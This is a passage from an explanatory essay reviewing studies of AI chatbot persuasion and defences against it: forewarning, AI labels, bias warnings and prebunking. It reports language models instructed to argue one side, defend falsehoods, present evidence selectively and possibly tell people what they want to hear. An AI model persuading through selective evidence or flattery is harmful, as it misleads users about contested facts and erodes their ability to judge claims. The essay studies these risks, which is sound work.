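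The blogger Scott Alexander argues for nearly the opposite in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). In psychology, learned helplessness means giving up after repeated failure, and Alexander recommends giving up on evaluating certain arguments. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around a series of cosmic catastrophes, and found him obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, was convinced again by the replies to them, and kept changing his mind for several more rounds.

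Alexander stopped being persuaded by Velikovsky after reading other cranks. Several were almost as persuasive, but they couldn't all be right, because one explained Noah's flood by the fall of Atlantis and another by a meteor strike. If five incompatible theories all seem proven, at least four of the arguments that convinced you are bad. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to accept what professors of archaeology believe. If someone now shows him a brilliant argument that the professors are wrong about the Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes sense but refuse to change his mind.

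He defends this with Bayes' rule. If false arguments in some field sound just as convincing as true ones, then finding an argument convincing has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change your odds. He applies this mainly to fields that he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments, and says he still trusts his own reasoning in most other cases. He thinks less educated people have good reason to apply it much more widely, because almost anyone with a talent for argument could talk them into anything.

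Mercier and Sperber's best cases are logic puzzles, where everything you need to check the answer is in front of you, so a good explanation is hard to fake. To check Velikovsky, Alexander's example, you would need to know what Velikovsky left out, and Alexander estimates that he would need thirty years to build up that knowledge. Group discussion also brings out missing facts, because other people may know them and have reason to mention them. Someone alone with a persuasive chatbot has nobody else to point out what is missing, so she has to know enough to notice it herself.

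The likelihood ratio won't always be 1, either. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, the students who disagreed with the adviser accepted its true answers about 1.7 times as often as its false ones. That ratio should move someone from even odds to 63 percent, which is useful, but a person who has just heard what sounds like a proof is likely to feel much surer than that. When GPT-4o argued for or against conspiracy theories, average belief moved about as far in either direction, which is closer to what Alexander has in mind.

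His policy would also keep people from correcting their false beliefs. The people in Costello and colleagues' experiments started out about 55 percent confident in theories that were mostly false. Ignoring every convincing argument would have protected them from the models that promoted those theories, but it would also have stopped the debunking models from helping them. As Alexander admits, the policy protects whatever people already believe, and in some circles the claim that astrology doesn't work is the one that sounds weird. He is also glad that some people ignore his advice, because they are the ones who discover when a basic, widely held belief is wrong.

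But Alexander deferred to archaeologists rather than keeping his old opinions. A professor's status is only a peripheral cue, but when you can't tell good arguments from bad ones, the fact that experts examined and rejected an argument may be better evidence than anything in the argument itself.

### When models move people in a good direction

A model can change people's minds without misleading them. Deliberative Polls give some idea of what well-informed changes of opinion look like, because participants hear more than one side.

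The bus lane example shows why this helps. Suppose a second speaker describes eight studies that did not find a fall in sales. A listener who takes everything at face value now has eight findings on each side, which cancel out, so she is at 50 percent. A listener who allows for selection knows that between eight and 12 of the studies found a fall. That is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so she should also be at 50 percent. The trusting listener was more than 30 points off when she heard only the chatbot, and now she has the right answer without being any more suspicious. The two listeners' answers match exactly because both speakers gave the same number of findings. A speaker who could produce three times as many as the other would still mislead the trusting listener.

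Hewitt and colleagues compared models with Deliberative Polls, using the results of four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. For each of the 65 proposals, they calculated how far average opinion had shifted in the poll and how far it shifted after people talked with a model. The proposals included giving every adult $1,000 a month, building new kinds of nuclear plant, and letting users control how predictable their chatbots are.

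The tendency for opinions to shift in the same direction held for both the questions about American policy (p = 0.02) and the questions about chatbots (p = 0.01). People who chatted with a model about travel showed no such pattern, so the shifts came from discussing the subject, not just from using a chatbot. The p-values mean the match is unlikely to be a coincidence, but they don't measure how close it was.

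In the polls on American policy, however, the gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by about 0.3 points on a 0-to-10 scale, while in the conversations it stayed about the same. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that models may tell people what they want to hear more than fellow citizens with opposing views do, but didn't test this. How good a conversation seemed was again a poor guide to its effect. People rated GPT-5 as less accurate, compelling and enjoyable than most of the other models, yet it shifted their opinions in much the same way.

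Agreement with a Deliberative Poll doesn't prove that a view is right. Experts have to choose the balanced material, and a model might sometimes have relevant information that the citizens never heard. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt accept that models could also move people in the right direction for the wrong reasons, for example by giving faulty arguments or only one side of the story. They would treat a match with the polls as mildly reassuring and a mismatch, or shifts in the opposite direction, as a cause for concern, but they don't think developers should train models to match the polls as closely as possible.

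The researchers asked people to treat the models in this experiment as discussion partners. The models were free to mention facts on both sides and were not instructed to persuade anyone. A model instructed to argue for one side might leave out facts that support the other. Repeating the comparison with such a model would show how much the resemblance to a Deliberative Poll depends on using models that aren't told to take a side.

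## Warnings and arguing back

In the conspiracy experiments, people treated a one-sided model's evidence as if it came from an impartial source. One possible remedy is to warn them beforehand that someone will try to persuade them, which psychologists call forewarning. Warned people change their views less, but it is less clear whether they judge the arguments better or just hold on to what they already believed.

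### How a warning could work

When a stranger on the phone asks a little too warmly how your day is going, you probably expect a sales pitch and listen warily. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, use this as an everyday example of a warning. The persuasion knowledge model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994, offers one explanation of why such warnings work. People learn over time how and why others try to influence them, and they use this knowledge to protect themselves once they recognize that someone wants to persuade them.

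Another explanation is counterarguing, a biased form of deliberation. Petty and Cacioppo found in 1977 that when people expected a message against their own view on a subject that mattered to them, they began thinking of objections to it and reasons for their own position before the message began.

In reactance theory, resisting persuasion involves even less thought about the subject. On this account, people value their freedom to think as they like, and when someone announces an intention to change their minds, they reject the message to reassert that freedom.

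The persuasion knowledge model is the only one of the three explanations in which a warning could help someone decide how far to trust what she hears, because she learns about the speaker's motives. The other two predict resistance whether or not the speaker deserves it.

### The older experiments on forewarning

Wood and Quinn combined experiments in which researchers warned people that a message opposing their view was coming. Across 17 comparisons of attitudes after the message, warned people ended up 0.38 standard deviations further from its position than people who received it without a warning. If attitudes in both groups follow a bell curve, about 65 percent of the unwarned people would be closer to the message's position than the average warned person.

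The messages still had some effect on people who were warned. Seven studies included a group that received neither the warning nor the message, and people who received both ended up 0.21 standard deviations closer to the message's position than that group.

Before the message arrived, warnings usually had the opposite effect, moving people 0.37 standard deviations towards the position they expected to hear. Wood and Quinn think people were protecting their self-image, since someone who expects to lose an argument can avoid feeling gullible by agreeing in advance. The shifts were largest when people expected to hear from an expert, and they mostly disappeared when researchers cancelled the message. A warning that emphasizes how persuasive AI is might therefore move a few people towards the chatbot's position, at least briefly, before it has written anything.

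Resistance after the message seems to have required thought. The table shows the average effect of a warning on attitudes after the message, in standard deviations. Negative numbers mean resistance.

| Circumstances | Effect of the warning |
|---|---|
| The main 17 comparisons | −0.38 |
| Subject with immediate consequences for the listener | −0.92 |
| Subject without such consequences | −0.01 |
| Distraction between the warning and the message | 0.20 |

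The figures for topics with and without personal consequences come from six experiments that compared the two. In four of them, researchers told students that a new university policy, such as replacing professors with teaching assistants, would start either soon or years later. Warnings made students resist only when the policy was likely to affect them. Warnings also had no detectable effect when people had to do an unrelated task before the message, presumably because they had no chance to prepare their objections.

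Warned people resisted persuasion better when they wrote down their thoughts before hearing the message. In Petty and Cacioppo's two experiments, people who did this ended up about 0.75 standard deviations more opposed to the message's position than people who heard no message.

Reactance does not explain this pattern well. If it did, a warning that someone intends to persuade you should produce more resistance than a warning that mentions only the topic and the speaker's position, because it threatens your freedom more. In Wood and Quinn's analysis, the two kinds produced about the same resistance.

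Warned people do think about the message, but not necessarily better. According to the Elaboration Likelihood Model, people who examine a message more carefully and fairly should resist weak arguments more and strong arguments less. Wood and Quinn tested whether the effect of warnings depended on the strength of the arguments and found no significant difference. The test is weak because it compares different studies with one another and includes only 17 comparisons, averaging 95 people each. Still, it provides no evidence that warnings mainly block bad arguments.

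### Why people argue less with an AI

People talking to a chatbot usually get no warning, and they may also be less inclined to object than they would be with a person. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking with an AI and others with another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies, with instructions to argue against each person's initial view.

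People who thought their partner was an AI argued less and changed their minds more. They openly disagreed less often, used fewer words like "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons in defence of their position. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade than a person. Many thought it couldn't genuinely hold an opinion, or that its opinions were hard-coded.

Tomaino suggests that people get some satisfaction from changing another person's mind and see little point in trying with a machine. But arguing also makes people more attached to their own views, because they have to think of another reason for those views each time they answer an objection. People who let the AI's points pass don't build up this defence.

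Changes to the procedure support this explanation. When the researchers described the AI as open to persuasion, or gave people the goal of persuading their partner, people argued more with the AI and its advantage over a supposed human shrank. The advantage disappeared when people received a message they couldn't answer.

In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, GPT-4.5 sometimes conceded when it was defending a falsehood, so the belief that AI never changes its position is also wrong, at least for some models. Arguing back could expose an error in those experiments, but a debate about when to exercise has no such error to expose. Under the mechanism Tomaino describes, someone who keeps finding reasons for a belief becomes more attached to it, whether or not it is true.

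People also seem to be less suspicious of an AI's motives. In *Receptive to AI*, Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025) ran four experiments in which 2,116 people read messages that contradicted their views. In one, everyone read the same message about universal healthcare, but some believed ChatGPT had written it and others believed an expert had. People rated ChatGPT as less biased and more informative than the expert. The largest gap was in how intent the writer seemed on persuading them, which they rated 5.3 on average for ChatGPT and 6.5 for the expert.

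In later experiments, people said they were more receptive to opposing arguments from an AI than from a social media influencer (on vaccination) or an advocacy group (on gun control). Influencers and advocacy groups invite suspicion, so these comparisons favour the AI. Lu and colleagues also say their evidence that this openness changes attitudes is preliminary. Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, quotes Tormala's caution that the research does not depend on whether the messages are accurate. If people are equally open to inaccurate messages, misinformation could spread more easily.

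A chatbot instructed to argue for one side can be more persuasive because people wrongly assume it is neutral. Warning them that it may have such instructions would correct that mistake.

### Warning people about a model's motives

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a warning of this kind in a study of 3,208 Americans. Before the conversation, some participants read that language models can sound confident and persuasive without being accurate or balanced. The warning added that models may emphasize one side of an issue, and that they sometimes make honest mistakes, but people can also prompt them to persuade or manipulate. The control group saw no warning.

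In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 used either facts or emotional appeals to argue about building denser housing. In the second, Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 political questions, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty. In both, the model argued against the person's initial position, or for a randomly chosen side if the person started near the middle.

Across the two experiments, warnings reduced attitude change by 48 percent, plus or minus about 11 percentage points. The reduction did not vary detectably between facts and emotional appeals or across political questions.

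The size of the reduction is less certain than that margin suggests. When Orchinik and Rand pooled the results in points instead of percentages, warnings reduced attitude change by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale. Attitudes in the control groups shifted by 8.4 points on average, so the reduction looks closer to a quarter than a half. That fraction is also only a rough estimate, because the two averages weight the two experiments differently. The warnings very probably worked, but the claim that they halved persuasion depends on how the researchers combined their results.

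Participants may also guess from a warning what researchers hope to find. Someone who has just read that models can manipulate people may not want to admit that a model has changed their mind. Some of the reduction in persuasion could therefore be in what people reported rather than in what they believed.

People's trust in generative AI fell by 0.8 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant, and the results are consistent with a drop of up to about 2.4 points. This should reassure anyone who worries that warnings will put people off useful tools. Distrust could still be the explanation, because a person can distrust the model she is talking to without changing her opinion of AI in general.

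In the second experiment, the warning for some people added that the model had instructions to persuade them to agree, or to disagree, with a particular claim. This addition had no detectable benefit. The general warning reduced attitude change by 3.2 points and the more specific one by 3.5.

That is surprising if people use warnings to decide how much weight to give the evidence, because knowing that this model has instructions to argue for one side is a much better reason to discount its evidence than knowing that some models do. People may have worked out which side it was arguing for from its first reply, or the general warning may have already made them as guarded as they would get. The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest benefit.

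Orchinik and Rand chose political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, so they could not test whether warned people were rejecting falsehoods in particular. They leave to future research whether a warning makes people more discerning and whether it also weakens beneficial persuasion.

### When a warning protects a mistake

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) comes closer to answering this, because the model in the study argued for the better-supported side. The 2,144 American participants each held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing. GPT-4.1 then tried to persuade them of the economists' view over three rounds of conversation. The researchers told it to be truthful and not to fabricate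 evidence.

Some Democrats read beforehand that the model's training data leaned right, and some Republicans read that it leaned left. A stronger version of the warning added facts about the political donations and remarks of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of him with either Donald Trump or the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi.

Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The stronger warning reduced this drop by 28 percent and the lighter one by 23 percent. Without a warning, 34 percent of people gave up their misconception completely, compared with 22 percent of those who saw the stronger warning. If the economists are right, the stronger warning left about one person in eight with a mistaken belief they would otherwise have given up.

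The warning didn't have to be accurate to work. Democrats and Republicans read opposite claims about which way the same model leaned. Both claims can hardly be true, so at least one party read a misleading warning, but the effect did not clearly differ between the parties.

It may have been reasonable for people to discount the model's arguments. The researchers had told it to choose its arguments strategically, so its evidence was selective even if it was true, and someone who knew this should have changed their view less. But the warning gave people a different reason to resist, the political leanings of a company's chief executive, which have little to do with whether rent control works.

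DiGiuseppe and Robison used the transcripts to investigate how people resisted. People who read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, and they were not clearly more dismissive. If they had simply dismissed the model, they should have put less effort into the conversation. The researchers measured argumentativeness by having another language model compare pairs of transcripts and pick the one in which the person was more argumentative.

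This looks like the reverse of what happened in Tomaino's experiments, where people who thought they were talking with an AI didn't challenge its points. In this case, people who thought the AI was on the other side began to argue with it, and it persuaded them less. But the arguing may not have caused the resistance, since people who remain unconvinced will have more objections.

DiGiuseppe and Robison interpret the extra arguing as motivated reasoning, in which people think hard to defend the conclusion they prefer. But some of their results suggest that people were reacting to the source more than defending their party's position. The warnings also worked on people whose misconception conflicted with their party's usual policy, such as Republicans who supported rent control, and they were not clearly more effective on strong partisans than on weak ones. People who said they knew more about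 the topic did not respond differently, which is some evidence against the idea that warnings help by getting people to apply what they know.

The stronger warning also slightly reduced people's general trust in chatbots, by 0.10 standard deviations, and reduced their willingness to use ChatGPT to challenge their opinions again by twice as much. With this warning, people who held a misconception were less likely to correct it that day and less willing to try again later.

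### Why labels do less than warnings

Some lawmakers have favoured a simpler notice, a label on AI-generated content. The European Union's AI Act requires one in certain cases, and members of the US Congress have proposed similar rules. One hope is that labels will encourage people to think critically about what they read.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read a message supporting one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. GPT-4o wrote every message, and the researchers corrected any factual errors. Some people saw a label saying an expert AI model wrote the message, some saw a label saying a human policy expert did, and the rest saw no label.

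Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points on average, and the AI label made no detectable difference. Compared with no label, the AI label could have reduced persuasion by at most about 1.7 points, or less than a fifth. About 95 percent of the people who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain the result. The label also did not clearly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

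Studies disagree about how much AI labels reduce persuasion. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they thought an AI had written them, especially compared with a human expert. In another experiment it describes, labels made little difference when the messages suited the reader's personality. Orchinik and Rand's warning may have cut persuasion by half, which would not fit what Gallegos and colleagues found.

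The table compares the notices in the three main experiments.

| Experiment | What people read | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | An expert AI model wrote this | None detected |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | AI companies try to reduce bias, but no system is perfectly neutral | None detected |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | The model's training data favours the other party | 23% lower |
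| DiGiuseppe and Robison | The same, with details about Altman's politics | 28% lower |
| Orchinik and Rand | Models can have motives of their own and may present one side | 46% lower |

The notices that worked gave people a reason to think the model might be working against them. A label that identifies AI as the author doesn't reveal a motive, and may even reassure people, since they tend to see AI as less biased and less intent on persuasion. The description of the model as an expert probably reassured them too. A "Sponsored" label, however, does reveal a motive.

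Telling people that AI makes mistakes also seems to do little to make it less persuasive. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, some people saw a general notice to treat the model's answers as helpful rather than definitive, but their agreement with the misconceptions fell by almost exactly as much as that of people who saw no notice.

Learning of a motive seems to matter more than being able to argue back, although no experiment here varied the two separately. The format could also matter, because people can't argue with a one-way message, and the experiments in which warnings about AI worked were all conversations. But format can't be the whole explanation. The older forewarning experiments mostly used one-way messages and still produced resistance, and the general notice failed even in a conversation.

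### Better judgment or distrust?

Being persuaded less is not in itself a sign of poor judgment. In the bus lane example, the trusting listener goes from 50 to 96 percent confidence when she should stop at 63. A warning that led her to allow perfectly for selection would cut that rise by nearly three quarters. By that standard, people in Orchinik and Rand's experiments might still have been too trusting.

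The same warning would mislead someone listening to the honest librarian, who draws studies at random. Warnings about motives are therefore most useful when they appear only on chatbots instructed to persuade, because a warning on every chatbot would make people discount the honest ones too. The company running a chatbot will often know whether it has such instructions, but the user usually won't.

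Even a well-placed warning gives people information only about the speaker, not about any particular claim. An advocate may be right, as the economists' advocate probably was. To benefit from a warning without rejecting true claims, a listener would have to look for what the advocate left out, and still change her mind if she found nothing important.

The evidence suggests that most people use warnings crudely. They do think, since distraction removes the warnings' effect and people who read the strongest warning about bias wrote more. But they seem to start from distrust and think mainly about how to defend what they already believe. Warnings reduced persuasion even when the model was truthful, and neither the strength of the arguments nor a precise account of the model's instructions made a clear difference. On present evidence, warnings help people resist persuasion, but there is only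 a weak case that they also help people judge which arguments to accept.

None of these experiments compared the effect of a warning on true and false claims, so none directly tested whether warnings help people tell the two apart. If warnings only make people argue for what they already believe, they will benefit only those who were right before the conversation began.

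## Prebunking

People who are only warned that someone will try to persuade them have to think of their own objections, and they tend to think of ones that defend what they already believe. Prebunking, also called inoculation, gives people objections along with the warning. They see a weakened form of a misleading argument or technique, with its refutation, before they encounter the real one. If this teaches them what is wrong with misleading arguments in particular, it could make them more discerning as well as harder to persuade.

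### McGuire's inoculation theory

The American psychologist William McGuire proposed inoculation theory in 1961 by analogy with vaccination. A vaccine exposes the body to a weakened virus to prepare it for the real one. McGuire thought that beliefs people had never heard questioned were vulnerable, like a body never exposed to a virus, because people had no practice defending them.

He expected inoculation to work in two ways. Learning that someone could attack a belief makes people feel threatened, which motivates them to defend it. Seeing some of the objections refuted in advance gives them arguments to use.

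McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis tested this in 1961 on health truisms, such as the advice to brush your teeth after every meal. Students went through supporting arguments for some truisms, and a few objections and their refutations for others. They later read strong attacks on the truisms and rated their belief in each one on a 15-point scale.

| What happened to the truism | Average belief afterwards |
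|---|---|
| No attack | 12.6 |
| Refuted objections, then an attack | 10.3 |
| Supporting arguments, then an attack | 7.4 |
| Attack with no preparation | 6.6 |

Supporting arguments barely helped, which fits McGuire's idea that people don't prepare to defend a belief until they see it threatened. In a companion experiment, refuting some objections also helped students resist different objections to the same truism.

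Banas and Rains (2010) pooled 54 comparisons from the next five decades. Inoculated people held on to their attitudes better than people who had received nothing, by about 0.43 standard deviations. Refuting the same objections that people later heard worked no better than refuting different ones. People who felt more threatened did not clearly resist more, although the theory predicts that they would. The overall effect is close to the 0.38 that Wood and Quinn found for warnings alone. Because the two figures come from different experiments, comparing them can't establish that refutations add little to a warning, but it gives no reason to think they add a lot.

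According to 1619 Education, McGuire believed that inoculation worked only for beliefs that nobody had challenged. The Cambridge psychologist Sander van der Linden thought it could also help people who had already heard the opposing arguments, and he has led much of the recent work on using inoculation against misinformation.

McGuire measured resistance to persuasion, and his method does not depend on the belief being true. A tenants' group could prebunk economists' arguments about rent control, and if the economists are right, its members would be harder to persuade of something true.

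### Prebunking a claim or a technique

A claim prebunk answers a particular argument. In the bus lane example, it might read: "You may hear that sales fell on six streets after bus lanes went in. Sales rose on thirty others." A technique prebunk explains a way of misleading people, usually with a harmless example, such as a diet advertisement that quotes the six customers who lost weight and ignores the thirty who didn't.

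Whoever writes a claim prebunk has to know what people will hear. A language model can invent a new argument for each listener, perhaps that bus lanes delay ambulances, and nobody can refute an argument before it exists. In the older experiments, protection did spread to other objections to the same belief, but someone still had to know which belief to defend. A technique prebunk could cover an argument that a model invents on the spot, on any subject, as long as the argument uses that technique.

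Technique prebunks also avoid disputes about the facts. In a University of Cambridge announcement about a set of prebunking videos, the psychologist Jon Roozenbeek said that the videos "make no claims about what is true or a fact". This makes them easier to show to people of all political views, but viewers don't learn whether any particular claim is true.

### Games and videos

Players of the online game Bad News learn common misinformation techniques by using them to build a following on a simulated social network. Researchers usually test such games by asking people to rate real and fake news items before and after playing.

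*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) tested five videos of about 90 seconds, each on one manipulation technique. The videos warn viewers about the technique, explain what is wrong with it and give a funny example, such as a clip from the cartoon *Family Guy*. In five experiments with 5,416 Americans, people watched either one of the videos or an unrelated one and then rated ten social media posts, some using the technique and others covering similar content without it.

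The table shows how much each video widened the gap between people's ratings of manipulative and neutral posts, in standard deviations.

| Technique in the video | Spotting the technique | Judging trustworthiness | Deciding what to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Incoherence | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
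| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

People became much better at naming the technique, but the average effect on their trust in a post was less than half as large, and the effect on sharing was smaller still. In terms of the fourth premise, people who found the fault did not always act on it.

Roozenbeek and colleagues also ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube. Within a day, some viewers saw a headline and had to say which technique it used. One headline on false dichotomies implied that the country had to choose between better schools and less street crime. Viewers did slightly better than similar users who hadn't seen a video. Across 22,632 answers, the effect was equivalent to at most 4.5 more correct answers per 100 people, just below the minimum the researchers had set in advance for a meaningful benefit.

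A later study on Instagram, *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger effect. It showed young adults in Britain a 19-second advertisement about emotional manipulation, with the invented headline "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer". In a poll one to ten days later, 59.6 percent of those who had seen it recognized the manipulation in another headline, compared with 38.2 percent of a control group. Five months later, the gap was still 22 points.

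This result is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Instagram's advertising system does not allow true random assignment, and the researchers polled only viewers who had watched at least half of the video. Those viewers may already have been more interested in manipulation. About 1 percent of the people who saw the poll answered it. The poll had only one headline and two possible answers, and because that headline was manipulative, the researchers couldn't tell whether viewers had also become suspicious of honest ones.

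### How fast the protection fades

The five-month result is unusual. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* describes five experiments, with 11,759 people in total, that tested inoculation by text, game or video. According to Faunalytics' summary, *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer*, the effect of the Bad News game was no longer statistically significant after nine days. The effect of a text about the scientific consensus on climate change had weakened after about 30 days, and the evidence was inconclusive on whether any of it remained. The video still worked at 30 days, and a 30-second version did as well as one nearly two minutes long.

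In all three formats, the protection faded fastest in the first few days. People who remembered more of the content kept more of their resistance, and memory predicted how much they kept better than motivation did. Reminders generally helped, but the benefit was often too small to be statistically significant. At 30 days, people who had been reminded how to spot manipulation still showed the video's full effect, while those who had only been given the warning again showed about 86 percent of it. As many as 60 percent of participants had dropped out of one experiment by then, so the comparisons between formats are rough.

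Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that the effect of the Instagram advertisement lasted because a single technique is easy to remember. They also acknowledge that the viewers who answered the later poll may have been the more motivated ones.

### More discerning or more suspicious?

People can get better at catching false headlines without getting better at telling them from true ones. Suppose people read 100 false headlines and 100 true ones, and researchers test two games meant to help them.

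| | False headlines they call false | True headlines they call false |
|---|---|---|
| Before any game | 60 | 30 |
| After the game that makes them suspicious | 75 | 46 |
| After the game that makes them discerning | 68 | 23 |

An experiment that used only false headlines would favour the game that makes people suspicious, because its players catch 75 false headlines instead of 68. But they also reject 16 more true headlines than before. Players of the other game reject almost the same total number of headlines as before, but they are better at choosing which ones to reject.

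Signal detection theory, which grew out of wartime research on radar operators, separates these two changes. It assumes that each headline gives a reader some impression of being false, and that she calls it false if the impression is strong enough. False headlines give a stronger impression on average, but the two kinds overlap. Discrimination is how far apart the two kinds are in her mind, and response bias is where she draws the line. The usual measure of discrimination is:

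d′ = z(share of false headlines called false) − z(share of true headlines called false)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. In the example, d′ is about 0.8 before any game. It stays at about 0.8 after the game that makes people suspicious and rises to 1.2 after the game that makes them discerning.

When people rate headlines on a scale, researchers can calculate both shares at every possible cut-off and plot them as an ROC curve. Someone who becomes more suspicious moves along the same curve, while someone who gets better at telling true headlines from false ones moves to a higher curve. This method also does not assume that impressions of true and false headlines are equally spread out.

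*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) applied it to five earlier studies of Bad News and a similar game, Go Viral!. Where the true and fake items were comparable, the games did not make players better at telling them apart, but did make them more inclined to call any item false. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham think this could do harm, since rejecting sound evidence that vaccines work is arguably worse than believing that phone masts spread COVID-19. Added suspicion also does more harm if people are already too suspicious, and Pfander, in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, raises the same worry about interventions that foster scepticism of news in general.

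Van der Linden and others replied with a larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people. Both games and videos helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news, without making them more suspicious overall.

In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford says the new analysis made him more inclined to think that inoculation works, but he is not fully convinced. He points out that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. If they share a flaw, such as test items with unrealistically obvious signs of being false, adding more of them doesn't fix it. He also notes that an independent study in 2024 collected new data and found that people became more sceptical but no better at telling true from false.

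Another meta-analysis supports the critics. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* pooled 30 experiments with 30,530 people and found that inoculation and media literacy training made people more likely to judge information false, but no better at telling true from false. Paying people for correct answers did make them better at this, without making them more suspicious. Shaw and Nave found something similar when they combined payment with feedback for people who could consult an unreliable chatbot.

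The studies may disagree partly because they define a correct answer differently. In the experiments by Roozenbeek and colleagues, the manipulative posts used the technique in the video but were not always false. Someone who has just learned about false dichotomies should do well on a test full of them, whether or not she has become better at recognizing falsehoods. Prebunking could then improve discrimination when the misleading items use the techniques it covers, and only add suspicion when they don't. This is a guess, but if it is right, the value of technique prebunking depends on how often misleading arguments use the techniques people have learned about.

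### Prebunks written by language models

Prebunks of specific claims go out of date quickly, and experts can't write one for every new rumour. In *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model could write them. Before the 2024 American election, 4,293 registered voters read an article by the model that either prebunked one of five election myths or discussed remote work. They then read a human-written article arguing for the myth.

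Belief in the myth rose from 4.9 to 5.3 on a scale from 0 to 10 among people who had read about remote work, but stayed at about 4.8 among those who had read the prebunk. The difference was smaller a week later but still detectable. Prebunks that nobody had reviewed worked as well as those that people had helped to improve.

The prebunks also increased belief in accurate facts about the election. This isn't clear evidence of discernment, because the prebunks defended confidence in elections, and someone who simply came to trust elections more would probably show the same pattern.

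In a second experiment, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026, *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*) gave 5,432 voters prebunking or neutral material from GPT-4o, mostly through a chatbot but sometimes as an article. Participants then read real published articles claiming, for example, that thousands of non-citizens were on Nevada's voter rolls. Prebunking lowered belief in the rumours by 0.32 points out of 10, and by 0.20 when the researchers contacted people again after the election. Prebunking articles worked about as well as the chatbot, although only 624 people were assigned to read one, too few to detect a small difference.

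The prebunk also reduced belief in rumours it hadn't mentioned. People who received material about voter rolls were less likely to believe rumours about non-citizens voting, and vice versa. This effect was 0.48 points, at least as large as the effect on the rumours the prebunk addressed. The protection could have spread in the way McGuire and Papageorgis found, or people may have become doubtful of any claim about election fraud. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because it measured belief in false rumours and general confidence in elections, but not belief in true reports of electoral problems.

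In *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot lead 65 people through common misconceptions about a health topic and prompt them to develop and rehearse their own refutations. On other topics, the same people read educational material, did a writing exercise in which they researched and refuted a misleading argument, or had no preparation. They then read a five-paragraph attack on a true claim that included misused citations.

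The chatbot produced more resistance than reading or writing did, after adjustment for people's initial susceptibility. Szabó and colleagues describe its advantage as nuanced, and the experiment was small. Every attack targeted a true claim, so the experiment measured resistance, as McGuire's did. A chatbot that made people equally good at defending false beliefs would have scored just as well.

A model's prebunk is itself an attempt to persuade, and it works partly by supplying facts. If a model can produce effective prebunks without human review, a dishonest campaign can use the model to produce them against true reports just as easily.

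### Would prebunking work against a persuasive model?

Most technique prebunks teach people to notice emotional language, false dichotomies, scapegoating and personal attacks. A model's argument may contain none of these, because models persuade mainly by supplying relevant, plausible facts. When researchers stopped a model from using evidence and reasoning to argue against conspiracy theories, it made plenty of emotional appeals but lost about two-thirds of its effect. The unrestricted model might therefore persuade someone who had learned to ignore every emotional appeal almost as easily as someone who hadn't.

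A sign of manipulation is useful only if it appears more often in misleading arguments than in sound ones. Van der Linden and colleagues cite research finding that misinformation contains more negative emotion than other content, so emotional language may be a reasonable warning sign on social media. But if a language model argues for true and false claims in the same calm style, the absence of emotional language has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't help readers tell which claims are true.

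Training could falsely reassure people. Four of the five videos that Roozenbeek and colleagues tested made people more confident that they could spot manipulation. Someone who checks a chatbot's argument for fallacies and finds none might then trust it more than she would have without the training, though no experiment discussed here tested this.

The most relevant technique to teach would be the selective use of evidence. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) tested three videos on 19,735 people. One video covered a similar technique, decontextualization, which means presenting material without the context that would change its meaning.

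Selection is harder to spot than a false dichotomy, though. Anyone reading the headline about schools and crime can see that a government could deal with both, but six accurate sales figures don't reveal that there were thirty others. A video could teach the listener in the bus lane example to ask how many streets the chatbot chose from, and to be less confident until she knows. That would bring her closer to the right answer but, like a warning, it could also make her doubt the honest librarian.

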